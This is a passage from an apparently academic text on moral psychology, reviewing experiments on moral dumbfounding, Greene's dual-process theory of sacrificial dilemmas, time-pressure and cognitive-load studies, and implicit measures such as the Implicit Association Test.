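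The share of students who said that what Julie and Mark did was OK rose from 20% at the start to 32% by the end, a difference of about four people in this small group. In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) take the other 68% as the study's implied rate of dumbfounding and think it is far too high. In their view, most people who condemn the siblings have a good reason, which is that they do not believe the story.

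They first asked 24 students how believable its details were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or the people close to them (20).

Next they interviewed 28 students, 21 of whom condemned the siblings. The interviewer went over the precautions the siblings had taken and told the students to assume that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, though students dropped most of their earlier reasons. At some point, 15 of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong.

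The interview changed what these 21 people were willing to say but not what they believed, so their answers only looked like dumbfounding. At the end of the session, all of them said they could not believe the interviewer's claim that the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if there were no harm.

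Some students had also abandoned reasons that the interviewer's assurance did not refute. Several had condemned Julie and Mark for the risk they took, just as a person can condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely because the driver *could* have killed someone. Others had said that incest is wrong in itself.

For their third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had neither kind of reason. Of 53 students, 14 believed that the siblings had come to no harm and also thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 nevertheless condemned the siblings, and the researchers interviewed them:

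- One changed her verdict.
- One gave up the principle that only harm makes such acts wrong.
- One explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks.
- One admitted the inconsistency and kept both his verdict and his principle.

This left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

The same study casts doubt on the idea that disgust directly causes condemnation. Students who found the story more disgusting were more likely to condemn the siblings, but disgust no longer made a significant difference once the analysis accounted for whether they thought the relationship would suffer. Haidt and colleagues had earlier found that people's condemnation of offensive but harmless acts depended more on whether seeing the act would bother them than on whether they claimed anyone was harmed. The two results may be compatible, because Royzman and colleagues measured physical disgust, and something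 can bother a person without making them feel sick.

### Having a reason and acting on it

Royzman and colleagues showed that most people who condemn Julie and Mark hold a belief that would justify doing so, but not that this belief produced the judgment. They accept that the judgment may have produced the belief, since people may sense that the act is wrong and infer that the siblings will suffer for it.

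McHugh, McGann and colleagues make this their main objection in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, and illustrate it with a conversation between two bored friends. John suggests a swim. Pat says that changing and drying off is too much effort. John agrees, and adds that the place will be packed because there is a surfing competition on. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. He endorses this reason for staying at home, but he had already decided to stay before he heard it.

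They therefore set a stricter test. Before presenting any arguments, they asked 110 participants to write down the reasons for their judgments of Julie and Mark. A reason counted as the basis of a participant's judgment only if the participant both wrote it down and agreed with it when the researchers presented it. Later, participants chose between three answers: there is nothing wrong with what the siblings did, it is wrong and I can give a reason, or it is wrong but I can't think of a reason. Twenty people (18%) chose the last.

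How many of those 20 remain depends on whom the researchers exclude. If they exclude everyone who agreed with either of Royzman's two reasons, 14 people remain and none of them is dumbfounded. If they exclude only those who also wrote the reason down, 52 remain and eight of them are dumbfounded.

The answers of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the siblings' behaviour are more revealing, because 12 of them agreed with at least one of the reasons meant to explain why others condemned it. Reasons that so many people accept without condemning the behaviour can't fully explain why others condemn it. Part of the problem is that one of Royzman's questions is only about bad consequences, and someone may expect the siblings to regret what they did but still think it was their own business.

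McHugh's test probably errs in the opposite direction. People leave things out when they type answers into a box, especially reasons that seem too obvious to mention, and a reason can guide a verdict without being the first thing a person writes. Even on this test, dumbfounding is uncommon. The eight people are 7% of the whole sample, whereas 62% said they could give a reason. Both sets of experiments contradict the original picture, in which about two thirds of people condemn the siblings for no reason they can name.

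### Rules that people cannot state

For years, nearly all the evidence came from Western participants judging the story of Julie and Mark. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave people outside the West several stories, each followed by counterarguments. The table shows how many participants chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

| Story | 42 Chinese students | 181 Indian participants |
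|---|---|---|
| Heinz steals the drug | 19% | 11% |
| Pushing a man off the footbridge | 21% | 26% |
| Julie and Mark | 17% | 18% |
| Eating part of a corpse | 31% | 24% |

In a third sample, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, 48 of the 210 people who answered about the footbridge gave this response, compared with 30 of the 211 who answered about Heinz.

The Heinz story serves as a baseline. Anyone who thinks Heinz acted wrongly can easily give the reason that he stole, so people who claim to have no reason may be tired, inattentive or in a hurry. The Julie and Mark story produced no more dumbfounding than the Heinz story among the Chinese students, and only seven percentage points more among the Indian participants. The corpse story produced 12 or 13 points more than the Heinz story in both groups. Royzman and colleagues made no comparison with Heinz, and the course notes criticise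 them for this because the original prediction was about the difference between the stories.

The three-way question is also a crude measure. When asked about Heinz, 28 of the 42 Chinese students chose one of the two answers beginning "It's wrong", but only 10 rated his action as wrong straight afterwards.

McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding by how people learn what is forbidden. Families rarely discuss incest or cannibalism. A child sees adults recoil and change the subject, and learns that these acts are wrong without hearing any arguments why. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament rejected a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults in less than a minute, without debate. An adult who grew up without hearing such arguments might well be unable to give any when a psychologist asks her to explain her judgment.

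This account fits the corpse case better than the footbridge case, because pushing strangers off bridges is not a subject that families avoid. A comparison with grammar may help with the footbridge. *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes the legal scholar John Mikhail as one of several writers who think moral judgment comes from fast, unconscious processes. Mikhail compares it to a speaker's knowledge of her own language. Most English speakers know that "a big red barn" sounds right and "a red big barn" sounds wrong. Few could state the rule for adjective order, but they follow it even with words they have just learned.

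A person who accepts diverting the trolley but refuses to push the stranger could be following a rule in the same way, perhaps the Kantian rule against using someone's body as a means of saving others. If she applies it consistently from case to case, her failure to put it into words reflects only a limit on her ability to describe it. She still has a reason, in the sense that something about the case regularly makes the difference to her.

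The comparison with grammar is limited because fluent speakers largely settle what counts as correct English by how they speak, while it is much less clear that a community's steady reactions settle what is morally right. The comparison can show how an unexplained moral judgment might still follow rules, but it doesn't establish whether the judgment deserves trust.

### When reasons change the verdict

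In one story in the third sample, a man promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week and then doesn't. Before the counterarguments, 75 people judged this wrong and 60 judged it acceptable, with the rest neutral. Afterwards, 47 judged it wrong and 85 acceptable. In another story, a car kills a family's dog, and the family cooks and eats it. The number of people who judged this wrong fell from 162 to 158.

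The study had no comparison group that rated the stories twice without hearing arguments, so some of this change must have occurred because people's moral answers normally vary from one time to the next. But that variation should go in both directions, and the verdicts on the broken promise moved mostly one way. Haidt's model also predicts the difference between the two stories. He expects argument to succeed where the intuition is weak, and the average first rating of the broken promise was close to neutral, while people condemned eating the dog much more firmly.

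Developmental psychologists have a different kind of evidence that verdicts respond to reasons. In a method that Larry Nucci and Turiel introduced in 1978, an interviewer asks a child about a misdeed, then asks whether it would be all right if there were no rule against it and whether people could change the rule. Even young children treat rules against harming people or treating them unfairly as binding everywhere and impossible to abolish, but they don't treat local customs this way. Haidt's reply about abortion has less force here because the interviewer removes one possible reason, the existence of a rule, and sees whether the verdict changes, which tests more than whether the child's justification happens to match her verdict.

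People's reasoning may also have shaped their judgments long before the experiment begins. McHugh and colleagues point out that people can adopt a principle deliberately and then apply it so often that it becomes automatic. Someone who gives up meat after months of arguing with herself may, ten years later, recoil from a plate of bacon before she has any conscious thought about it. A psychologist who timed her response would record an intuition followed by a justification, as in links 1 and 2. But her justification would be true, because she would be giving the argument that originally changed her mind.

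The order in which a verdict and a reason appear therefore reveals little about whether the reason matters to the person. Researchers can learn more by changing the facts and seeing whether the verdict changes, as the interviewers do with children and the CNI dilemmas do with adults. If the shopper had stopped objecting to the cages once the vet told her the hens were healthy, her concern about illness would have been as real as she said. Since she still objects, her verdict remains good evidence that something about the cages offends her values, but the reason she gave is poor evidence of what it is. A researcher could investigate by asking her about a cage with more room, or about healthy hens that never go outside, and seeing which change removes her objection.

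## Fast and slow moral judgment

Haidt expects intuition to produce most moral verdicts, whatever the verdict. The psychologist Joshua Greene thinks different processes tend to produce different verdicts. In his dual-process account, an automatic emotional aversion pulls people towards deontological answers, while controlled reasoning, which is conscious and effortful, leads them to utilitarian ones. The thought of pushing a stranger off the footbridge triggers the aversion at once, so most people refuse, and those who approve have to override it. Throwing a switch provokes little aversion, so people can decide by comparing how many would die either way.

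If this is right, people whom a researcher hurries would mostly express aversions, and the same people given more time would make more utilitarian judgments. Anyone who wanted to know their values would have to choose between the two sets of stated judgments. Greene later argued that the utilitarian set deserves more trust, but the choice matters in practice only if the two sets differ.

### The evidence Greene began with

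In 2001 Greene and colleagues used fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, while people judged whether the actions in various dilemmas were "appropriate". They divided the moral dilemmas into personal ones, like the footbridge, and impersonal ones, like the switch. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal dilemmas produced more activity in regions associated with working memory. People were also markedly slower when they called a personal action appropriate than when they gave any other answer, as one would expect if they were fighting an aversion. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) reviews these results critically.

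These scans compared brain activity between stories rather than between answers, so they could show that the footbridge is more upsetting to think about than the switch, but not that the upset caused anyone to refuse. A 2004 follow-up compared answers. When people approved of a harmful personal action, they had more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which Greene's team associated with abstract reasoning and self-control. But they also had more activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the regions the team had linked to emotion. Most of these regions take part in many kinds of thinking, so activity in one of them is weak evidence of what kind of thinking a person was doing.

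McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the 2001 data and found that the difference in speed came from a few dilemmas in which almost everyone rejected the action. People reject such actions quickly, which can make approval look slow by comparison even if nobody is overcoming an intuition. Greene replied that they had confused his theory with the distinction between personal and impersonal dilemmas, and that the theory could hold without it. Baron and Gürçay later analysed 26 experiments and found that response time did not reliably predict which answer people gave. Rare answers tend to be slow, and in dilemmas that divide people evenly, utilitarian and deontological answers take about equally long.

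Brain scans can only show what accompanies a judgment. *Cognitive Load Selectively Interferes with Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Greene, Morelli and colleagues, 2007) tested whether reasoning causes utilitarian answers by interfering with that reasoning. The 82 participants read dilemmas on a screen while digits scrolled past underneath. In one condition they could ignore the digits, and in the other they had to press a key whenever they saw a 5. The extra task, a form of cognitive load, slowed utilitarian answers by about three quarters of a second but did not slow deontological ones.

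The theory predicts this pattern for speed. It also led Greene's team to expect fewer utilitarian answers under load, but distracted people gave the same mix of verdicts, a little more slowly. The result may be evidence about how people reach utilitarian answers, but a researcher who wanted to know what they valued would have recorded much the same thing with or without the digits.

Greene's best evidence comes from patients with brain damage. In one study, six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in social emotion, approved of actions like pushing the stranger more often than matched controls did. Emotion therefore probably supports the deontological answer, since people who had lost part of their emotional response gave it less often. A later study found that such patients reach these utilitarian answers faster than healthy people. That fits the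 idea that healthy people have to overcome an aversion, but it also suggests that working out the costs and benefits is not slow in itself.

### An aversion learned from punishment

Greene's account does not explain why people have a strong aversion to pushing and hardly any to switches. In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each suggested an answer based on research into how people and animals learn from reward and punishment, which distinguishes two systems. The model-free system stores a value for each kind of action based on how that action has turned out before, without representing what it will lead to this time. The model-based system uses knowledge of the situation to work out the likely outcomes of the available actions, then chooses by comparing those outcomes.

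A standard equation describes how the stored value changes:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the value stored for the action, r is the reward or punishment that has just followed it, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. After each experience, Q moves part of the way towards r. Suppose a child who has never been punished for shoving (Q = 0) shoves another child and gets a punishment worth −10, and that her learning rate is 0.5. If this happens three times, the stored value changes as follows:

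- after one punishment: 0 + 0.5 × (−10 − 0) = −5
- after two: −5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 5) = −7.5
- after three: −7.5 + 0.5 × (−10 + 7.5) = −8.75

Each punishment moves the value of shoving someone halfway from its current level to −10. Years later, when she imagines standing on the footbridge, shoving someone has a value of −8.75. She has never been punished for flipping a railway switch, so that action still has a value of about 0.

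In the footbridge case, the model-based system would instead compare one death with five and favour pushing by four lives. If 500 people were threatened, the system would favour pushing by 499, but the stored value of shoving would still be −8.75, because the equation has no term for the people on the track. The stored value is also slow to change. If shoving stopped having any bad consequences for her (r = 0), it would take three more shoves to bring the value from −8.75 to about −1.1.

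The numbers are invented, and applying the equation to moral dilemmas is a hypothesis, but this hypothesis presents intuition more favorably than Greene's original account does. An aversion formed in this way summarizes experience and is usually useful, since shoving people tends to hurt them. It goes wrong in unusual cases, where the action has different consequences from the ones that shaped the aversion.

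It also raises a doubt about whose values an aversion reveals. The child learned from what adults punished. If they had punished her for playing with children of another religion, she would have developed an aversion to that under the same equation, and it could have persisted after she came to think the rule was unjust. A fast reaction of this kind may be good evidence of what her parents and teachers cared about but poor evidence of what she cares about.

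### Hurry and distraction

If slow reasoning produces utilitarian answers, time pressure should make those answers rarer. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues tested this in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds. The others had to wait 35 seconds before answering, with no time limit after that. Participants judged the switch and footbridge dilemmas, and also whether to divert deadly fumes from a hospital room with three patients into a room with one, and whether to throw an injured person out of an overloaded lifeboat. The table shows how many said that the harmful action was morally right.

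| Dilemma | Answered within 35 seconds | Answered after 35 seconds or more |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% |
| Lifeboat | 46% | 51% |
| Average of all four | 48.6% | 45.3% |

The overall difference could easily be due to chance. In the clearest single result, hurried people were more willing to push the stranger off the footbridge, the case where Greene's theory most firmly predicts the opposite.

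The footbridge story and its question come to about 120 words, which take most people around half a minute to read, so 35 seconds left little time for reasoning. Some people may also have read too quickly to be sure what they were agreeing to. That would push answers towards an even split, which could account for part of the rise from 15% to 25%.

Tinghög and colleagues also had 311 Swedish students answer the dilemmas with or without cognitive load. Some watched a video while trying to ignore words on the screen, and others remembered seven-digit numbers. Utilitarian answers fell from 50.7% to 46.0% under load, which was again within the range of chance. Quinlan and Cohen think the samples were too large for low statistical power to explain these null results. That is fair for the time-pressure experiment, but the load experiment could reliably detect only an effect about twice as large,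 so it could have missed a small one.

Several other experiments did find what Greene predicted. Suter and Hertwig found that time pressure made people less willing to approve of harm in dilemmas like the footbridge, in experiments with only 67 and 80 participants. Cummins and Cummins found the same in a series of experiments with 508 participants. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* lists further studies in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers while remembering digits or patterns of dots, and describes the question as still debated.

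In one of the dot-pattern experiments, Trémolière and Bonnefon varied whether killing one person would save five people or 500. Load reduced approval of the killing when five lives were at stake but not when 500 were. The researchers took this to mean that the benefit of saving 500 is obvious without much thought. Critics pointed out that the number of lives saved made no difference to approval among people with little to remember. The number affected only people under load, which is hard to explain if people need spare mental capacity to consider numbers.

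Load might also reduce utilitarian answers just by making people more reluctant to act, and the CNI model can detect this effect. Gawronski and Ng describe two experiments, each with 194 American participants, in which load increased I, the general preference for inaction, but did not change sensitivity to consequences or norms. If load raised I from 0.6 to 0.8 for the person in the earlier worked example, her rate of action in a trolley-like case would fall from 0.44 to 0.37, making her look less utilitarian even though her concern for consequences had not changed.

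In a German study of 199 people, time pressure lowered sensitivity to consequences, as Greene would expect. But telling people to think carefully instead of answering intuitively made no detectable difference to any of the three parameters, and in three British studies, asking people to think about the reasons for their choices made them more sensitive to norms.

Gawronski and Ng combined the available CNI studies and found that more reflection was associated with slightly more sensitivity to both consequences (a correlation of 0.08) and norms (0.12). Reflection accounts for roughly 1% of the differences between people in each case. Some of these studies measured how reflective people are rather than changing how much they thought, so the relationship may not be causal. If it is, it suggests that reflection makes people more responsive to what is morally relevant in a case, including the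 rules that Greene assigned to the fast process.

The Swedish, Austrian and American participants also made choices with real money. They could keep a small sum ($2.50 in the United States) or give it to a charity, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision. Time pressure again made little difference overall. People who had at most seven seconds to decide gave the money away 44.1% of the time, and people who had to wait at least seven seconds gave it away 46.3% of the time.

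### Kahane's objection

The footbridge dilemma has another weakness as a test of Greene's theory. Most people's intuition is to refuse to push the man, so the utilitarian answer is also the counterintuitive one. In *On the Wrong Track*, Kahane (2012) argues that researchers have confused the content of the answer with the process behind it. The pattern they attribute to utilitarian thinking may appear whenever someone goes against an intuition.

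Kant held that it would be wrong to lie even to prevent a murder. Most people find it obvious that one should lie, so here the deontological answer takes more effort than the utilitarian one. Kahane and colleagues wrote dilemmas of this sort and asked 18 people for their unreflective judgments. If at least 13 agreed, the researchers classed that answer as intuitive and its opposite as counterintuitive. They then scanned the brains of a different group while its members answered the dilemmas. Brain activity differed mainly between intuitive and counterintuitive answers. Refusing to tell a harmless lie and agreeing to push the stranger, for example, produced strikingly similar patterns, though the first answer is deontological and the second utilitarian.

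This result is evidence against a fixed link between utilitarian answers and controlled reasoning, but it does not firmly establish Kahane's alternative. People rated the counterintuitive answers as harder to give but did not take longer to give them. These answers came with more activity in an area that earlier studies had linked to emotional conflict and guilt, but not in the regions usually associated with deliberate reasoning.

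Kahane also asks what the slow reasoning is for. People who refuse to push also know that five is more than one, so it can't be for working that out. He thinks people use it to weigh a duty to save lives against a duty not to harm. When researchers offer the choice, those who approve of pushing nearly always call it permissible rather than required, whereas a strict utilitarian would call it required. In another study, people who gave such answers tended to feel guilty about them. If Kahane is right, many utilitarian answers come from people who take the rule against killing seriously but think that five lives outweigh it in this case. Recording them as caring only about totals would misdescribe their values.

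Kahane reports that Greene replied privately that the theory is meant as a general claim about intuitive and counterintuitive judgments. Kahane answers that nobody had presented or understood it that way, and that in this form it is close to a truism, because it would mean only that going against an intuition takes effort, which implies nothing about utilitarianism.

*Cold or calculating?*, a later paper by Kahane's own group, offers Greene some better support. People who enjoy effortful thinking gave more counterintuitive utilitarian answers than others did, but not more counterintuitive deontological ones. If reflective people were merely better at resisting intuitions, they should have given more of both kinds of answer. However, the paper found no sign that these people were reasoning harder while they answered.

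The learning-based version explains Kahane's cases more easily than Greene's original account. Children often get into trouble for being tactless and get thanked for being polite, so a white lie may have acquired a positive stored value. The quick answer would then be to lie, which also has the better outcome. But researchers can explain almost any intuition afterwards by supposing a suitable history of rewards. To test the theory properly, they would have to find out something about what each person has learned before asking for her judgment.

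Many of the dilemmas may also lack the conflict that researchers attribute to them. Five professional philosophers examined a set adapted from Greene's early studies and judged that only 48% of the personal dilemmas and 45% of the impersonal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option. In the others, researchers can infer little from the label "utilitarian" about an answer's content or the thinking behind it.

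### The first answer and the final one

Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, asked participants to answer each dilemma twice to see whether individuals changed their answers, which comparing a hurried group with an unhurried one cannot show. Participants first answered quickly while another task took up some of their attention, then considered the same dilemma again without these constraints and gave a second answer. If Greene's account is correct, people who end up with a utilitarian answer should usually have started with a deontological one and corrected it.

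Quinlan and Cohen report approximate results. They leave out the final row of the table, which is what remains after adding up the others.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | about 5% |

In 87.5% of cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer was too. Most people who favoured saving the greater number therefore did so before they had much chance to reason about it.

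About half of the people who began with a deontological answer switched to the utilitarian one (11 out of every 21), while only about 6% of those who began with a utilitarian answer switched to the deontological one (5 out of 79). Greene could fairly point out that reconsidering did favour the utilitarian answer, but he was mistaken about how often people need to reconsider to reach it.

Even this shift might not come from reasoning about outcomes. *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, treats Bago and De Neys's results as hard to reconcile with the early CNI results. The two may be connected if cognitive load makes people more reluctant to act, since the utilitarian answer usually requires action. Some people may have answered "don't" while distracted and "do" once the distraction ended, without thinking any harder about the five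 lives. Running the two-answer experiment with all four versions of each CNI dilemma would show whether this happened.

In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene accepts De Neys's argument that sacrificial dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one, and he says the theory needs revision. He still thinks, largely because of evidence from patients with brain damage, that separate emotional and rational processes are in conflict. The concession is considerable, because if both answers can arise quickly, a deontological answer is no more "the intuition" than a utilitarian one. Gürçay and Baron had already proposed a similar account, in which both answers are available from the start and the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma.

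### How often the two answers differ

In Bago and De Neys's experiment, the first and final answers differed in about 16% of cases. The time-pressure results are compatible with this. Because 25% of hurried people and 15% of unhurried people approved of pushing the stranger, at least 10% would probably have answered differently under the other condition. For the other three dilemmas, the minimum is between 4% and 7%. As with the framing experiments, the true figures could be much higher.

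Some of the one in six would probably have changed even without reflection. In the week-apart study, 14% of verdicts changed, though its seven-point scale and longer gap make that figure only a rough guide. On the other hand, people who have just given an answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would hide some real changes of mind.

When people reflect briefly on sacrificial dilemmas, their considered answers probably differ from their quick ones between 10% and 20% of the time. The rate is probably higher for difficult cases. Nearly four fifths of the first answers in Bago and De Neys's experiment were utilitarian, so many of the dilemmas cannot have been very divisive. The people choosing between kidney patients changed their minds most often when the patients were evenly matched.

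The estimate covers only a few minutes of thought. None of these experiments gave people the new information or the weeks of reflection that a considered judgment may need. If a researcher asked the shopper about a photograph of a cage twice, two minutes apart, her answers would very likely match, but they might differ if she visited farms before answering again.

A researcher would usually record the same verdict whether they used people's first answers or their final ones. Out of 1,000 pairs of answers like the ones Bago and De Neys collected, about 840 would match. Using the final answer instead of the first would change 110 verdicts from deontological to utilitarian and about 50 in the other direction, raising the utilitarian share from 79% to 85%. Agreement between the two answers doesn't show that either is right, or that reflection has confirmed the intuition. People who use their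 extra time to find arguments for what they already think, as Haidt expects them to, would also give the same answer twice.

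## What implicit measures detect

A quick verdict on the footbridge is still an answer to a question. Hurrying the shopper would not help much if she wanted to hide her view of hen cages or had never worked out what it was. Psychologists developed implicit measures for such cases, using response speed or errors.

### The Implicit Association Test

In the standard Implicit Association Test (IAT), a participant sorts pictures and words using two keys. To test the shopper's attitude to cages, a psychologist would first have her practise sorting photographs, pressing the left key for cages and the right key for open fields. She would then practise sorting words, pressing left for unpleasant ones like "filth" and right for pleasant ones like "joy".

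Next she sorts photographs and words together. She presses the left key for a cage or an unpleasant word and the right key for a field or a pleasant word, and the computer records how long she takes. After practicing with the keys for the photographs swapped, she does a second combined block, in which cages share a key with pleasant words. If she connects cages with unpleasant things, she should find this block harder and respond more slowly.

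Her score, called D, is the difference between her mean response times in the two combined blocks, divided by the standard deviation of her response times. If she averages 850 milliseconds when cages share a key with pleasant words and 700 when they share one with unpleasant words, and the standard deviation is 300, her score is (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5. Slower people tend to have bigger gaps, and the division adjusts for this. Someone who averages 1,700 and 1,400 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 600, also scores 0.5.

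A score of 0.5 could mean that she dislikes cages, that she likes fields, or both. A single-category version of the test avoids this ambiguity. In *Are implicit attitudes toward dishonesty associated with self-serving dishonesty?*, Hatta, Ueda and colleagues (2022) had people sort pleasant pictures, unpleasant pictures and words about dishonesty, with 1.5 seconds for each. The dishonesty words shared a key with the unpleasant pictures for 72 test trials, then with the pleasant pictures for another 72. Everyone did the two stages in that order, so practice or tiredness could have raised or lowered all the scores. Researchers can still compare people, but a score of zero would not show that someone is neutral about dishonesty.

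Participants do not judge that anything is wrong in either version of the task. A person might be slow to pair toothache with pleasant words because it is unpleasant, without expressing a moral view.

### Murder, then baking

In *Implicit moral evaluations*, Cameron, Payne and colleagues (2016) designed the Moral Categorization Task, in which people make moral judgments. Participants see a yellow word for a tenth of a second, then a blank screen for slightly less, then a blue word. They have to ignore the yellow word and press one key if the blue word names something morally wrong and another if it doesn't. Some words name wrongs, such as "murder" and "theft", and others name harmless activities, such as "baking" and "golf".

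In the first experiment, 65 students had 400, 500 or 800 milliseconds to answer, depending on their group. Time pressure led to mistakes, which depended on the yellow word. With the 400-millisecond deadline, students called a harmless activity wrong 47% of the time when the yellow word was one like "murder" and 34% of the time when it was also harmless.

Cameron and colleagues explain the mistakes with a model of the same family as the CNI model. It also has three parameters, though its I has nothing to do with inaction:

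- I (intentional judgment) is the probability that the person manages to judge the blue word itself.
- U (unintentional judgment) is the probability that the yellow word determines her answer when she doesn't manage this.
- B (response bias) is the probability that she answers "wrong" when neither word determines her answer.

The probability that she calls "baking" wrong after seeing "murder" is therefore

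(1 − I)U + (1 − I)(1 − U)B

In the model, U is zero after a harmless yellow word, which leaves (1 − I)B. The estimates for the 400-millisecond group were I = 0.32, U = 0.35 and B = 0.51. They give 0.68 × 0.35 + 0.68 × 0.65 × 0.51 = 0.46 after "murder" and 0.68 × 0.51 = 0.35 after a harmless word, close to the students' actual rates of 47% and 34%.

When people had 800 milliseconds to answer, the parameter I rose to 0.76, but U hardly changed, at 0.38. The extra time made people better at following the instructions, so the yellow word had fewer chances to influence them, but its influence when it had a chance was about as strong as before. This is reasonable evidence that U captures an unintended reaction.

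It is less clear that the reaction is a moral one. In the second experiment, some of the yellow words named misfortunes, such as "cancer" and "bankruptcy". U was 0.21 after words for wrongs and 0.12 after words for misfortunes, and a later experiment gave almost the same figures. Moral content seems to increase the effect, as Cameron and colleagues argue, but more than half of the effect appears with words that have no moral content. When the blue word was itself a misfortune, students called it morally wrong more than half the time, and the model fitted the data only after the researchers excluded those trials. People who have half a second to answer apparently find it hard to distinguish moral wrongs from other bad things.

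Scores on the task have some connection with moral character. Among 235 participants, those with a higher U for wrongs scored lower on psychopathic tendencies (a correlation of −0.20) and attached more importance to being a moral person (0.24). These correlations account for about 4% and 6% of the differences between people. U had no clear connection with how much money people said they would need to violate their moral standards.

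Cameron and colleagues also tried the task on voters in May 2012, when North Carolina held a referendum on a constitutional amendment that would recognise only marriages between one man and one woman. They approached people leaving polling stations and gave them a version of the task in which "gay marriage" was one of the yellow words. U for gay marriage was 0.71 among the 29 who had voted for the amendment and 0.10 among the 34 who had voted against it, but the difference was not statistically significant. Many voters ignored the deadline and made hardly any mistakes, which left little data for estimating U. The 95% confidence interval for the first group ran from −0.05 to 1.46, although U is a probability and must lie between 0 and 1. Cameron and colleagues call the result preliminary.

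The voters also rated how wrong they thought gay marriage was, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each extra point multiplied the odds of having voted for the amendment by about five. The voters had just cast their ballots and may have wanted to sound consistent, but on this evidence a researcher would learn far more about their votes from the direct question.

### Tests of honesty

Many voters were happy to give their opinion on gay marriage. Implicit measures should have more of an advantage on subjects where people have a reason to misrepresent themselves, such as cheating.

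In *Implicit and explicit attitude dissociation in spontaneous deceptive behavior*, Jung and Lee (2009) gave 60 people a chance to cheat for money, and 22 did. Those who cheated answered questions about deception much as the honest participants did, but they showed a greater preference for deception on an Implicit Association Test (IAT).

Perugini and Leone (2009), in *Implicit self-concept and moral action*, built an IAT to measure whether a person more readily associates herself with morality or with immorality. In their first study, the score helped to predict whether participants honestly reported a result that would have bad consequences, even after accounting for their ratings of their own moral character. In the second, the IAT predicted a real moral action, while the self-ratings predicted what people said they would do in imaginary situations. This pattern would make sense if people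 think of the person they hope to be both when they rate themselves and when they answer hypothetical questions. But the IAT measures moral self-concept rather than values, so a thief who thinks he is decent because he never robs the poor might get a high score.

Hatta and colleagues tried to confirm the link between implicit attitudes and cheating. Their participants took the dishonesty IAT and came back four weeks later for what they thought was a study of paranormal powers. They privately predicted coin flips, saw the results, and said whether they had been right. A correct prediction earned them 100 yen in some rounds and cost them 100 yen in others. In the first experiment, participants claimed to be right 60% of the time when a correct prediction earned them money and 38% of the time when it cost them money, so some of them were lying.

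The two experiments, with 68 and 58 people, each compared IAT scores with claims in both kinds of round. In all four estimates, people with a more negative implicit attitude to dishonesty cheated less, as expected, but none of the estimates is statistically significant. Those for cheating to avoid a loss came closest to significance (standardised coefficients of 0.23 and 0.24). This pattern suggests a link, but one too weak to be of much use for judging whether a particular person values honesty. IAT scores showed no link with lying when it would only earn or save money for strangers. Hatta and colleagues suggest that people may not think of lying for someone else's benefit as typical dishonesty.

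### Reliability and prediction

Studies of moral evaluation are few and mostly small. Far more research uses IATs to measure prejudice. Its results may not carry over to moral evaluation, but they show what this type of measure can do with thousands of participants.

Scores on implicit measures are not very stable over time. Hatta and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Gawronski's group on attitudes to race, politics and the self. The average test-retest correlation was 0.54 for implicit measures and 0.75 for direct questions on the same subjects. For comparison, people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas a week apart correlate at 0.66.

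Instability limits how well a measure can predict behaviour. If all the instability is noise, a test with a retest correlation of 0.54 will show only √0.54, or 73%, of the correlation with behaviour that a noise-free version would show. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* tested implicit measures of several prejudices against 250 outcomes and found an average correlation of 0.079 for the IAT. At that correlation, 52 or 53 of every 100 people who scored above the median on the IAT would be above the median on the outcome, compared with 50 by chance. Dividing by 0.73 to correct for noise raises the correlation to about 0.11, so noise explains only a small part of the weak prediction.

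The single-category IAT did slightly better (0.098). The evaluative priming task, which flashes one word before another, did worst (0.028). This gives some reason to doubt the Moral Categorization Task, which also relies on priming, although Cameron's model, unlike a simple priming score, separates the influence of the first word from general carelessness.

*Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* (Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues, 2019) reviewed two decades of this work, including several meta-analyses, and concluded that the IAT predicts behaviour weakly and adds almost nothing to what people say about themselves. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Data from Behavior Analysis on Anti-Black Bias* is more positive. It cites a meta-analysis by Oswald and colleagues as evidence that the test predicts behaviour modestly, and one by Kurdi and colleagues as evidence that prediction depends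 on how closely the test matches the behaviour. It also notes that small effects can matter to a society. A bias that changes one hiring decision in fifty would affect many people in a large labour market, though it would still be a poor guide to what any one employer cares about.

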